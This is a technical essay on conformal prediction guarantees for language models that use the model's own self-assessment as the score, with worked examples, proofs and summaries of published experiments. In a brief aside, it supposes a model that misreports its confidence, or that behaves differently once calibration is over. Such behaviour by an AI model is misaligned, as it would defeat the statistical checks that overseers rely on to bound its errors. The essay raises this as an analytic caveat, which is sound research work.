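# Using a Language Model's Own Self-Assessment as the Score in Conformal Guarantees

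## What a conformal guarantee promises and where the score enters

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that limit how often a predictive system errs. The methods treat the system as a black box. They need only a set of examples with known answers and one assumption about how those examples relate to new ones, and they assume nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. The limit holds for a hundred examples as well as for a million. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s, mostly for classification and regression. Since about 2023, several groups have adapted it to large language models.

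Language models get some answers wrong, and the wrong answers read as fluently as the right ones. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) describes such fabrications ("hallucinations") as frequent and adds that models' confidence levels often fail to match their error rates. A hospital or law office might tolerate errors if it knew an upper limit on their rate, say one in ten. Conformal methods supply such a limit, provided that every answer comes with a number ranking it as more or less trustworthy. That number can come from any source, including the model that wrote the answer.

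### The procedure and its proof

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which keeps the examples that set the threshold apart from those that trained the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe for "nonconformity" scores, where a high value means a bad fit. With the sign reversed, so that a higher conformity score means a more trustworthy answer, the steps are these:

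1. Collect n questions with known correct answers, from the same source as the questions that users will ask. This is the calibration set.
2. Fix a conformity score, a rule that gives a number to any pair of question and answer.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an error level α and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down.
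5. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score reaches the threshold.

The correct answer to the new question is then among those kept with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α = 10%. Then (n + 1)α is 10, and the threshold is the 10th-smallest score among the 99 correct answers. The proof that a new correct answer will score at or above this threshold nine times in ten relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new one does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as a bank of exam questions, even though they are not independent.

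When the new correct answer's score is sorted with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (leaving ties aside), provided the 100 examples are exchangeable and the scoring rule treats them all alike. It misses the threshold exactly when it takes one of the ten lowest places, because those are the places with fewer than ten calibration scores below them. That happens with probability 10/100, so the new correct answer passes with probability 90%. In general, the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1), which is at most α and less than 1/(n + 1) below it. Ties can only raise the pass rate. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the score, so a poor score still gives a valid guarantee.

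A small calibration set limits how low α can usefully be set. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.005, k rounds down to zero, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold and the procedure has to accept every candidate.

The scoring rule must also be chosen without looking at the calibration answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), describes two ways to break this requirement. The first is to calibrate on examples the model was trained on. The model tends to fit these examples too well, so their correct answers score higher than new correct answers do, the threshold ends up too high, and the miss rate exceeds α. The second is to fit two models, compare their errors on the calibration set, and then calibrate the better one on that same set. With a language model, the first can happen when the calibration set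 is copied from a public benchmark that may have been in the training data, and the second when someone picks a prompt for eliciting confidence because it did well on the calibration questions.

The 90% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over both the new question and the draw of the calibration set. A user, however, has only one calibration set. If the examples are independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and scores have no ties, then the fraction of all correct answers that score below a randomly drawn one is uniform between 0 and 1. The share of future correct answers that miss the threshold is therefore distributed like the 10th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, and the share that passes follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), or 0.09/101, which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.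 One team's threshold might pass 93% of correct answers and another's 87%, without either team having made a mistake. For 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates put the usual range at 88% to 92%.

The 90% is the probability that a correct answer passes, not the probability that a passing answer is correct. If wrong answers also score well, many of them will pass too. Work on language models has therefore used the same method to provide three different guarantees.

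### Three promises

**A set that contains a correct answer.** This is the original promise. For a multiple-choice question, step 5 can check each option in turn, but free text has no list of options. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling responses from the model one at a time. The procedure discards any response that is too similar to an earlier one or whose estimated quality is too low, and adds the rest to the set. It stops once a score for the whole set is high enough or the sampling budget runs out. A separate function determines whether a response is acceptable; for a radiology report, it checks the findings against an expert's.

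This leaves three thresholds to set (for similarity, quality and stopping), which a single ranking can no longer determine. For each combination of thresholds, Quach and colleagues test the hypothesis that it fails more often than ε. They keep only the combinations for which the calibration data reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, at least a share 1 − ε of new questions get a set containing an acceptable response. The δ bounds the chance of drawing a calibration set for which this fails, whereas the marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets. If no combination passes the tests, for instance because the model hardly ever writes an acceptable response within the budget, the procedure has to decline the task or fall back on a trivial answer.

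A reader who wants one answer has little use for a set of them. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced claim filtering, which splits a response into single claims, scores each one, deletes those that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter text. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) states the target as a probability of at most α that the filtered response contains any false claim.

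Calibration works on whole responses here, although the scores belong to claims. Say a calibration response makes four claims:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true |
| B | 0.7 | false |
| C | 0.6 | true |
| D | 0.3 | false |

To remove every false claim, the threshold must be just above 0.7, the score of claim B, so this response contributes 0.7 to the calibration. In general, each response contributes the highest score among its false claims, or the lowest value on the scale if it has none. Because a higher number is now worse, the threshold comes from the upper end of the sorted numbers. With 99 responses and α = 10%, it is the 90th smallest. By the same rank argument as before, the highest-scoring false claim in a new response falls below this threshold with probability 90% (again ignoring ties), and the filter then removes it along with every other false claim.

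The method can also remove true claims, as it does with claim C, because a false claim scored higher. If no claim survives, the system abstains by returning nothing, which counts as a success because an empty response contains no false claim. The proof requires this option so that every response has some threshold at which it contains no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto define a claim as true if a chosen reference, such as the relevant Wikipedia pages, entails it. In their own labelling, they counted claims they could not verify as failures, along with false ones.

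**An average loss below a level.** The no-false-claim target is harsh on long answers. One slip in twenty claims fails it just as twenty slips do. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the verdict of pass or fail with any bounded loss that never grows as the procedure becomes more cautious. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration example i at caution setting λ, and B for the largest loss possible. The method picks the least cautious setting at which

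(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

B is the worst possible loss, used in place of the new example's loss, which is still unknown. Suppose we knew that loss and chose the least cautious setting that keeps the average of all n + 1 losses within α. This setting would be no more cautious than the real one, which was chosen using B. Exchangeability makes the new example equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the hypothetical setting is at most α. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss at the real setting is also at most α. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 if the correct answer misses the threshold and 0 otherwise. With 99 questions and α = 10%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, which allows nine misses and again gives the 10th-smallest score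 as the threshold.

The loss that most people would want for text, the share of false claims among those kept, breaks the rule about caution because it can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. In the four-claim response it starts at 2 in 4. Deleting D lowers it to 1 in 3, deleting C as well raises it to 1 in 2, and it reaches zero only when B is deleted too. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses of this kind for which their algorithm misses its target by almost any amount. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this is more cautious than necessary if the loss goes up and down a lot.

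*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares that repair with a second one, which averages the losses first and then takes the worst value. The second gives a lower curve but compares it with α directly, without the finite-sample correction that B provides. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that falls with caution makes the choice of setting stable, and the second shows that stability controls the risk. Roughly, the choice is stable if a setting chosen without a given example does about as well on that example as a setting chosen with it. A loss that sometimes rises with caution might therefore still be safe if one can show stability another way. A simpler solution is to divide the number of false claims kept by the number of claims in the original response. That ratio never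 rises as claims are removed, but it makes a filter that deletes mostly true claims look better than it is.

### Where the score comes from

All three guarantees assume that a score is already available. A self-assessment score comes from the same model that produced the answer, and there are four main ways to get it.

- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is of a claim.
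- **Agreement between samples** is the frequency with which a claim turns up again when the model answers the same question several more times.
- The **yes/no probability** is the probability that the model puts on "Yes" rather than "No" when a prompt asks whether its own claim is true.
- **Hidden states** are the vectors that the model computes at each layer while it reads or writes text, and a probe, a small classifier trained on those vectors, turns them into a score for correctness.

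Mohri and Hashimoto use the first two, with OpenAI's GPT-4. Their agreement score counts repeats among five extra samples, so it takes only six values and ties are common. They break ties with the stated confidence.

An external checker takes its score from a source other than the model, such as a search engine, a reference text, a person or a second model. Quach and colleagues, for example, use separate models trained to judge whether one text follows from another to help identify reliable sentences in summaries. The proof applies equally to both kinds of score, but they can catch different errors. A model that has learned a false birth date may state it with high confidence, repeat it in every sample and then put a high probability on "Yes" when asked whether it is correct, whereas a reference page can contradict it. If the calibration labels also came from the model, the guarantee would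 limit disagreement with the model, not error about the world. The proof doesn't depend on whether a self-assessment score also reflects what the model represents as true, which is a question of honesty.

Since the proof uses only the order of the scores, stated confidence need not be accurate as a probability. A model that wrote "95%" beside every true claim and "90%" beside every false one would be badly overconfident, but its stated confidence would still be a perfect conformity score. The usual measure of a score's quality, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also depends only on order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the four-claim response, the true claim scores higher in three of the four pairings of a true claim with a false one,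 so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC is an imperfect guide to how much text a filter will keep, because it weights every pair of true and false claims equally, while claim filtering depends on the highest-scoring false claim. For example, a response might contain three true claims and two false ones. If their order from highest to lowest score is true, true, false, false, true, the AUROC is 4/6, and a threshold that removes both false claims can keep two true ones. If the order is true, false, true, true, false, the AUROC is the same, but a threshold that removes both false claims can keep only one true claim.

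## Proofs: any score gives a valid guarantee, but a poor one gives little else

### What the proof requires of a score

The rank argument uses only the order of the scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that if you apply the same non-decreasing function to every number in a list, the k-th smallest number is still the k-th smallest afterward. So if you square every confidence between 0 and 1, or take its logarithm, the threshold changes in the same way as the scores, and exactly the same answers pass.

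This holds only if the same function is applied to every question. If a model added ten points to its confidence only on history questions, it would change how history answers rank against answers in other subjects, so different answers would pass. The guarantee would still hold, because it holds for any score, including the altered one.

Besides being chosen without sight of the calibration answers, the scoring rule has to treat calibration examples and new ones alike. This takes some care with self-assessment scores because many of them are random. If a model answers the same question five more times, a claim might appear in three of the answers on one run and four on the next. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) prove validity for a score computed partly from hidden states by counting the random draws as part of the example. Each example then consists of a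 question, its correct answer and any randomness used in sampling and scoring. If these examples are exchangeable and one fixed function computes a score from each, the scores are exchangeable too, and the rank argument still holds despite the random sampling. The argument would fail if the model took five samples during calibration and twenty in use, because the function would no longer be the same.

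Full conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover, is more permissive because it lets an example's score depend on all the other examples, as long as shuffling them doesn't change the score. A score produced by putting the calibration examples into a language model's prompt would often fail this condition, since the model's answer can change with their order.

The proof asks nothing else of the score, which need not be calibrated, informative or sincere. Mohri and Hashimoto state their theorem for any scoring function, and two of the functions they try are deliberately crude: one gives each claim a random number, and the other ranks claims by how early they appear in the response. The theorem covers both, just as it covers GPT-4's stated confidence. It would also cover a model under instructions to misreport its confidence, provided that the model misreported in the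 same way during calibration and in use. (If it behaved differently once calibration was over, exchangeability would fail.)

### What the score decides

Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the score is pure noise, the prediction set is a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to include the correct one as often as required. For a multiple-choice question with four options and α = 10%, each option has a 90% chance of being included, whether or not it is correct. The set therefore includes the correct answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but it contains 3.6 of the four options on average and so tells the user almost nothing.

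The size of the sets can affect later steps that use them. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) use conformal sets to remove options from multiple-choice questions, then ask the model again with the shortened list. In a first test on questions with fifteen options, they find that accuracy rises almost steadily as they remove wrong options at random. But the conformal step also removes the correct option in up to a share α of cases, and the model then cannot answer correctly. A good score makes up for that loss by removing many wrong options, while a random one removes few. The researchers note that the model's own probabilities for the options can be overconfident and biased towards certain options, which often makes the sets large, so they train a replacement score.

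In theory, the best possible score is the true probability of a candidate answer given the question. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives this score (with the opposite sign, as a nonconformity score) by treating the choice of score as a choice of statistical test. The prediction set contains the candidates that the test fails to reject, so a more powerful test, meaning one that rejects wrong candidates more often, gives a smaller set. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test at a given error rate. The true probability works best as a score because adding the most probable answers first gains the most coverage for each answer added. A model's stated confidence would be an ideal score if it equalled this probability, or if it only put all question-answer pairs in the same order. Nobody knows the true probabilities, though, so the result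 doesn't establish how close any model comes to the ideal.

### Five claims per response

An invented example, worked out by arithmetic, shows how much the quality of the score matters for claim filtering. Suppose every response contains five claims, each claim is true with probability 0.8, and claims and their scores are independent of each other. Suppose also that the calibration set is so large that the threshold hardly varies between draws.

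Without a filter, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of responses contain no false claims. The target is 90%. If the filter keeps a share f of the false claims, each claim has probability 0.2f of being both false and kept, so the share of responses without a false claim is (1 − 0.2f)⁵. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives f ≈ 10.4%, the largest share of false claims the filter can keep and still meet the target. This limit applies to every score in this example, and scores differ only in how many true claims the filter keeps.

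A random score doesn't separate true claims from false ones, so it keeps 10.4% of each. For scores in between, if true and false claims both have normally distributed scores with equal variance, and their averages lie d standard deviations apart, an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to d ≈ 1.29 and an AUROC of 0.55 to d ≈ 0.18. The threshold then has to lie 1.26 standard deviations above the average score of false claims, and the share of true claims kept is the part of their distribution above it.

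| Score | True claims kept | Kept claims that are true | Responses left empty | Non-empty responses free of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (AUROC 1) | 100% | 97% | under 0.1% | 90% |
| AUROC 0.82 | 51% | 95% | 6% | 89% |
| AUROC 0.55 | 14% | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Random (AUROC 0.5) | 10% | 80% | 58% | 76% |
| AUROC 0.18 | 0.5% | 17% | 88% | 16% |
| Always reversed (AUROC 0) | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

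All six rows satisfy the same guarantee, that at most 10% of responses contain a false claim. (The perfect score's 97% assumes that the filter lets through as many false claims as the guarantee allows.) With the random score, 80% of the surviving claims are true, the same as in the original text. The filter meets the guarantee by removing so many claims that 58% of responses are left empty and the rest have only about 1.2 claims each.

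An AUROC of 0.55 is hardly better. A self-assessment score at that level, though measurably better than chance, could keep fewer true claims than a filter that returns whole responses at random. Suppose all five claims in a response share a single random number as their score, so that the filter returns either the whole response or nothing. About 67% of responses contain a false claim, so the filter can return about 15% of responses before more than 10% of all responses go out with an error. It then keeps 15% of true claims, slightly more than the score with AUROC 0.55, although its own AUROC is 0.5. However, two-thirds of the responses it returns contain an error.

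The result in this example depends little on how false claims are spread across responses, but heavily on response length. If one response in five were entirely false and the rest entirely true, the random score could keep 13% of claims instead of 10%. With twenty claims per response and everything else as before, the filter can keep at most 2.6% of false claims. A score with AUROC 0.82 then keeps 26% of true claims instead of 51%, so long responses need a much better score to keep as many true claims at the same target.

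The last two rows of the table describe scores that rank false claims above true ones. This could happen on questions about popular misconceptions, if a model were more confident in the common error than in the less familiar truth. Such a score does worse than chance, but the guarantee still holds. In the extreme case, 90% of responses are empty and the other 10% contain only false claims. Every claim the user reads is then false, even though the share of responses with an error is within the 10% the guarantee allows. The score does carry information, since reversing its ranking would give a good score, but someone would have to notice this on separate data before calibrating.

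### Why an empty response counts as correct

The example relies heavily on counting empty responses as successes, which follows from Mohri and Hashimoto's definition of a correct response as one that a reference entails. They associate each response with the set of all statements that entail it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" has a smaller set than "Lincoln was born in the United States", because fewer statements are specific enough to imply it. Deleting claims makes the response vaguer and the set larger. Once no claims are left, the set contains every statement, so it must contain the reference.

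An empty response is thus the counterpart of a prediction set that lists every possible answer, since both are certain to be right but give no information. An empty prediction set, by contrast, counts as a miss because it doesn't contain a correct answer. Comparisons of abstention rates between the two kinds of method need to account for this difference.

Users may care only about the responses they actually read, in which case the error rate should be computed over non-empty responses alone. The marginal guarantee doesn't bound that rate, as the last column of the table shows, but other methods can. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example from outlier detection, where the system returns an empty set for inputs that look unfamiliar. They limit both the share of ordinary inputs that the system wrongly flags and the share of misses among the inputs it does not flag, using the kind of hypothesis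 tests that Quach and colleagues use to choose their thresholds. Applied to claim filtering, such a test would reveal a poor score. With the random score, raising the threshold until almost nothing is kept leaves non-empty responses with a single claim, which is true 80% of the time. No threshold makes 90% of the non-empty responses error-free, so with enough calibration data the test would almost always find no acceptable setting, whereas the ordinary procedure would meet its guarantee by leaving most responses empty.

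### The floor set by sampling

Claim filtering can always fall back on the empty response. Methods that return a set of sampled answers have no such fallback. If none of the sampled answers is correct, changing the score or the threshold cannot add a correct one to the set.

Wang and colleagues sample a fixed number of responses to each question, group those that give the same answer, and score the groups. A calibration question with no correct sample gets the worst possible score. Suppose that 15 of 99 calibration questions have no correct sample and α = 10%. The threshold is the 10th-lowest score, which is the worst possible, so every sampled answer passes, and the set still lacks a correct answer for about 15% of questions. Wang and colleagues put the lowest manageable error level at the number of calibration questions with no correct sample divided by N + 1, where N is the size of the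 calibration set. In this example, that level is 15%. Their coverage theorem tacitly requires α to respect this limit too. Its last step equates passing the threshold with having a correct answer in the set, but when the threshold is the worst possible score, questions with no correct sample also pass.

More samples lower the floor, but how much depends on the question. If the model gives the right answer with probability 5% on each independent try, the chance of never seeing it is 60% after ten samples, 36% after twenty and 8% after fifty. (Wang and colleagues use these three sample sizes for different benchmarks.) If the model has learned something false and gives the right answer once in ten thousand tries, fifty samples make practically no difference.

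Wang and colleagues keep the calibration questions that have no correct sample, even though these questions make the threshold useless. Dropping them would change the calibration distribution, leaving only questions for which the model can find the answer. New questions would still include some for which it can't, and nobody can tell in advance which those are.

Claim filtering has a similar limit, though it affects completeness and not validity. A filter can only delete claims, so if a summary of a patient's history leaves out an allergy, no score for the remaining claims will bring it back, and the summary can still pass as free of error.

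### Set size and remaining uncertainty

The sampling floor concerns answers that the model never gives, but a more general limit applies even when every possible answer is available. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) derives this limit from the theory of communication over noisy channels. It treats a conformal set as a receiver's list of possible messages, which counts as an error if the true message isn't on it.

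Their bound uses the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which measures how uncertain the correct answer Y remains, on average, once the question X is known. In bits, it is 0 if the question settles the answer and 2 if four answers remain equally likely. For K possible answers, a set of size |C|, and α below one half, the bound is

H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − |C|), given a miss] + (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · E[log |C|, given a hit],

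where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α), and E stands for the average. The right-hand side is the cost of identifying the correct answer in two steps. The first step is to learn whether the answer is in the set, which takes at most h(α) bits on average. The second is to pick it out from the |C| answers in the set or, after a miss, from the K − |C| answers outside it. The uncertainty can't be larger than the information needed to remove it.

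Rearranging the bound gives a minimum average size for the sets. Correia and colleagues derive a simplified version. With ten options, α = 10%, a large calibration set and 2 bits of remaining uncertainty, it implies that the sets must contain at least 2.3 options on average, whatever the score. The simplified bound is loose. If all ten options are equally likely, it gives a minimum of 6.3, but the true minimum is 9 because each option has to be in the set 90% of the time.

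Small sets with valid coverage are evidence that little uncertainty remains. Large sets are ambiguous, because either real uncertainty or a bad score can produce them. For factual questions, a bad score is usually the relevant explanation. "In which year was Lincoln born?" has one correct answer, so H(Y|X) is zero and the bound allows sets with a single member. If it takes five candidate years to reach 90% coverage, the uncertainty comes from the model.

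Correia and colleagues give a version of the bound that suits this situation better. When the conformal method uses only the model's output Ŷ and not the question, H(Y|Ŷ) can replace H(Y|X). If the output is a chosen option and a stated confidence, H(Y|Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only those two things. No score computed from them can reduce it, but further evidence can. Correia and colleagues show how to include such side information in the score, and they expect smaller sets because extra information never increases conditional entropy. For a language model, the side information could be a search result or a reference page, which gives an information-theoretic reason why an external checker may succeed where self-assessment cannot.

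The argument is weaker for hidden states. These vectors may encode the whole question, and entropy ignores how hard it is to work out the answer from the question, so the minimum falls back towards zero for factual questions. Wang and colleagues add that the bound assumes a fixed list of possible answers, whereas their method samples a new list for each question. They use the bound to explain why smaller sets are worth having and do not claim that it proves their score is superior.

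None of these results measures how good any actual model's self-assessment is. The coverage theorem holds for the random score as well as for the one with AUROC 0.82, and the entropy bound depends on a quantity that nobody knows for open-ended questions. Finding out whether GPT-4's stated confidence belongs near the top or bottom of the table requires scoring claims whose truth someone has checked. A team can start with the labelled responses it needs for calibration, setting the threshold on half of them, running the filter on the other half, and counting how many true claims survive and how many responses come back empty.

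## Proofs: guarantees on average and guarantees for particular kinds of question

If a team sorts its filter's results on held-out responses by subject, it may find that an overall success rate of 90% combines very different rates. Suppose 80% of questions concern well-known subjects and the filter succeeds on 97.5% of them, while the other 20% concern obscure subjects and it succeeds on only 60%. The average is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the obscure questions account for four-fifths of the failures, and someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets a response with a false claim 40% of the time.

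### Why self-assessment makes error rates uneven

Some unevenness would arise with any score. Take responses of five claims again, and suppose that 10% of claims are false on well-known subjects and 50% on obscure ones. If a single threshold lets through the same share of false claims in both groups, it can let through 12% of them and still achieve an overall success rate of 90%. The filter then succeeds on 94% of responses about well-known subjects and 73% of those about obscure ones, because the obscure responses contain more false claims.

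Self-assessment can widen this gap, because a model may be most overconfident on the subjects where it is least accurate. The rates of 97.5% and 60% result if the filter passes 5% of false claims about well-known subjects and 19% of those about obscure ones.

Cherian and colleagues found such a gap in biographies. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people sampled from Wikipedia, scored each claim by agreement between samples, and used a language model to check the claims against Wikipedia passages. They used each person's page views in January 2023 as a rough measure of how much the model was likely to have read about them. They counted a response as a success if the filter left at most three false claims in it. With one threshold for everybody, the success rate varied with page views and was substantially lower for people likely to be rare in the training data.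 People with fewer than 100 views made up about 1.5% of the data, so failing on all of them would have raised the overall failure rate by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

### The impossibility result

The most direct remedy would be a separate guarantee for each question, with a success rate of at least 1 − α whatever the question's features. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) showed that when the features vary continuously, so that no exact value recurs, no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. As *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) summarises the result, any method that reaches the target for every feature value and every possible distribution must produce trivial prediction sets.

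The reasoning is easiest to follow for claim filtering. For any question, we can draw a region around its features so small that a calibration set would almost never include a question from it. Suppose a second world is identical to ours outside that region, but every claim the model makes inside it is false. In that world, the filter must return an empty response to this question at least 90% of the time. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the filter must do the same in ours, even if every claim it deletes is true. Because this applies to any question, the filter has to leave 90% of all responses empty. A filter that ignores the scores and returns the whole response one time in ten, at random, would do just as well.

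Long prompts rarely recur word for word, so the same practical difficulty arises even though prompts are strings of text and not points on a continuum. A guarantee for a group of questions is more practical, because a group can contribute many calibration examples. Lei and Wasserman proposed a compromise called local validity. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) places it between marginal and conditional validity and treats it as a special case of "Mondrian" predictors, which divide the examples into groups and calibrate each group separately. The rank argument then applies inside each group, but this requires more labels. With α = 10%, each group needs at least nine calibration responses before the filter can keep anything.

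A team that can't name the groups beforehand could instead lower the overall error level. If at most 2% of all responses contain an error, then in any group that makes up at least 20% of questions the error rate is at most 2/20, or 10%. This protects every group of that size, known or unknown, but it discards more true claims. In the five-claim example from the previous section, with a score of AUROC 0.82, raising the target from 90% to 98% cuts the share of true claims kept from 51% to 22%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies what can be achieved between marginal and exact conditional guarantees, and *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* cites related work showing that even relaxed targets remain difficult.

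### Thresholds that vary with the question

Separate calibration becomes awkward when groups overlap, as "medication questions" and "long answers" do, or when the relevant feature is a number such as page views. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès deal with both cases in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to a long list of weighted averages. Write S for an indicator that is 1 when the method succeeds on a new question X and 0 when it fails. Success at exactly the rate 1 − α for every X is the same as

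E[f(X) · (S − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

If f is 1 for every question, this is the marginal guarantee. If f is 1 for medication questions and 0 for all others, the equation sets the success rate among medication questions at 1 − α. The impossibility result rules out requiring the equation for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for weighted sums of a few features chosen in advance. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this restricted requirement among the feasible definitions that partly bypass the impossibility.

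The threshold comes from quantile regression, which fits a line (or a surface, with several features) that a given share of the data lies below. In claim filtering, each calibration response contributes the score of its highest-scoring false claim, and the threshold should lie above that score 90% of the time. The regression minimizes a loss that adds 0.9 for each unit by which the score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising a constant threshold slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 0.9 for every score above it and raises the loss at a rate of 0.1 for every score below it, so the loss is smallest when nine scores lie below the threshold for each one above. With a feature such as page views, the same balance must hold when the responses are weighted by that feature, which gives the equation for each permitted f.

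The new response's number is unknown, so the method tries different values for it. For each trial value, it fits the regression to the calibration data plus that value. The threshold is the largest trial value that doesn't exceed its own fitted threshold. Because the fit treats all n + 1 responses the same way, exchangeability carries the balance over to the new one. This simple version can be slightly too cautious, but a randomised version achieves exact equality.

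The protection covers only the features someone has listed, and it can make prediction sets larger. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that the method's sets were significantly larger than optimal in its experiments, partly because of the stronger guarantee.

Cherian and colleagues applied the method to claim filtering. In the biography experiment, their threshold was a cubic function of page views, calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500, over 200 random splits. The success rate was close to the target at all levels of popularity. The filter kept more claims than the single threshold did for people with popular pages and fewer for the others. The theorem covers averages weighted by cubic functions of page views, but the researchers checked success within bands of page views, so the good result within bands is empirical. To prove it,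 they would have needed an indicator for each band among the features.

### Lower guarantees for harder questions

Distributing errors fairly doesn't improve a weak score. The filter can reach a 90% guarantee only by deleting most of the response when false claims score high. Cherian and colleagues propose instead letting the error level depend on the question and reporting it to the user. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering for a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole response, while filtering for a 63% guarantee left nearly all of it.

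Reporting a different probability for each question is useful only if the probabilities are right. A constant threshold guarantees only that the average success rate equals the average reported probability. In a simulation of that case, Cherian and colleagues found no correlation between the reported probability and the true one. They fixed this by adding the reported probability to the list of features. If the features include indicators for narrow ranges of that probability, the theorem implies, for example, that 70% to 75% of responses labelled between 70% and 75% are free of false claims.

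Their main test used MedLFQA, which combines four sets of medical questions and had about 4,850 questions before they removed some unrelated to health. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into claims. The researchers used about 1,400 questions to learn a score and a rule for the error level, then randomly split the rest 100 times into 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions. The features were the lengths of the prompt and response, the mean and spread of the agreement scores, and the source of the question.

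The score was a learned weighted sum of four simpler ones: agreement between samples, stated confidence, the probability of "T" over "F" when the model judged its own claim (a form of the yes/no probability), and the claim's position in the response. Three of the four are self-assessment scores. At a fixed 90% guarantee, the learned combination kept 39% of claims on average, against 24% for agreement alone. With the adaptive level, which aimed to keep at least 70% of claims, the filter met that aim for most responses and reported probabilities between 50% and 85%. These matched the observed success rates in bands five points wide. (The lower end reflects a choice, since the researchers capped the error level at 50%.)

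These rates depend on how the claims were labelled. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote the answers and supplied the scores, also judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Physicians wrote the references for only 201 questions, and language models wrote many of the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the calibration works as the theorem predicts for labels of this kind, but weaker evidence about whether the claims are medically true.

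Biographies were harder because the scores tracked the truth less well, so Cherian and colleagues allowed three false claims per response. When they allowed none and still tried to keep most of the text, the method rarely reported a probability above 50%.

### Two methods from 2026

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same quantile regression to sets of sampled answers, which succeed if they contain a correct answer. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), sets a looser threshold for questions that look difficult. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each problem, a separate verifier model scored them, and the average score served as the measure of difficulty. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, difficulty also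 depended on how much the sampled answers disagreed. Self-assessment, in the form of agreement between samples, can therefore help to set the threshold even when another model supplies the score.

Ye and colleagues prove that the success rate is at least 1 − α under any non-negative weighting built from the chosen features. For GSM8K, these weightings are quadratic functions of difficulty. They don't include the five difficulty groups on which the researchers tested the method, so the group results are again measurements:

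| Test and target | Worst group, one threshold | Worst group, learned threshold without correction | Worst group, CFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The middle column uses an ordinary regression that leaves out the new question, so it has no proof. This regression accounts for most of the improvement on simulated data and all of it on GSM8K. A still simpler rule, which returns only the top-ranked answer, reached 96.4% overall on GSM8K and 86.5% in the worst group, while CFC's sets averaged 2.35 answers.

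The GSM8K version of CFC also cuts each set off after its best-scoring accepted answer, which the theorem doesn't cover. On TriviaQA, with a target of 80%, the shortened sets contained a correct answer 76.2% of the time. Full sets did so 80.1% of the time overall. In the worse of two groups, they reached 76.3%, compared with 65.1% under a single threshold. The proof treats the features as fixed in advance, but Ye and colleagues used the calibration data to define the TriviaQA groups.

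In a third test, on image captions, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct both wrote and scored the captions, so the score was a self-assessment. At a target of 97%, the worst group rose from 85.2% with one threshold to 95.2% with the full-set version.

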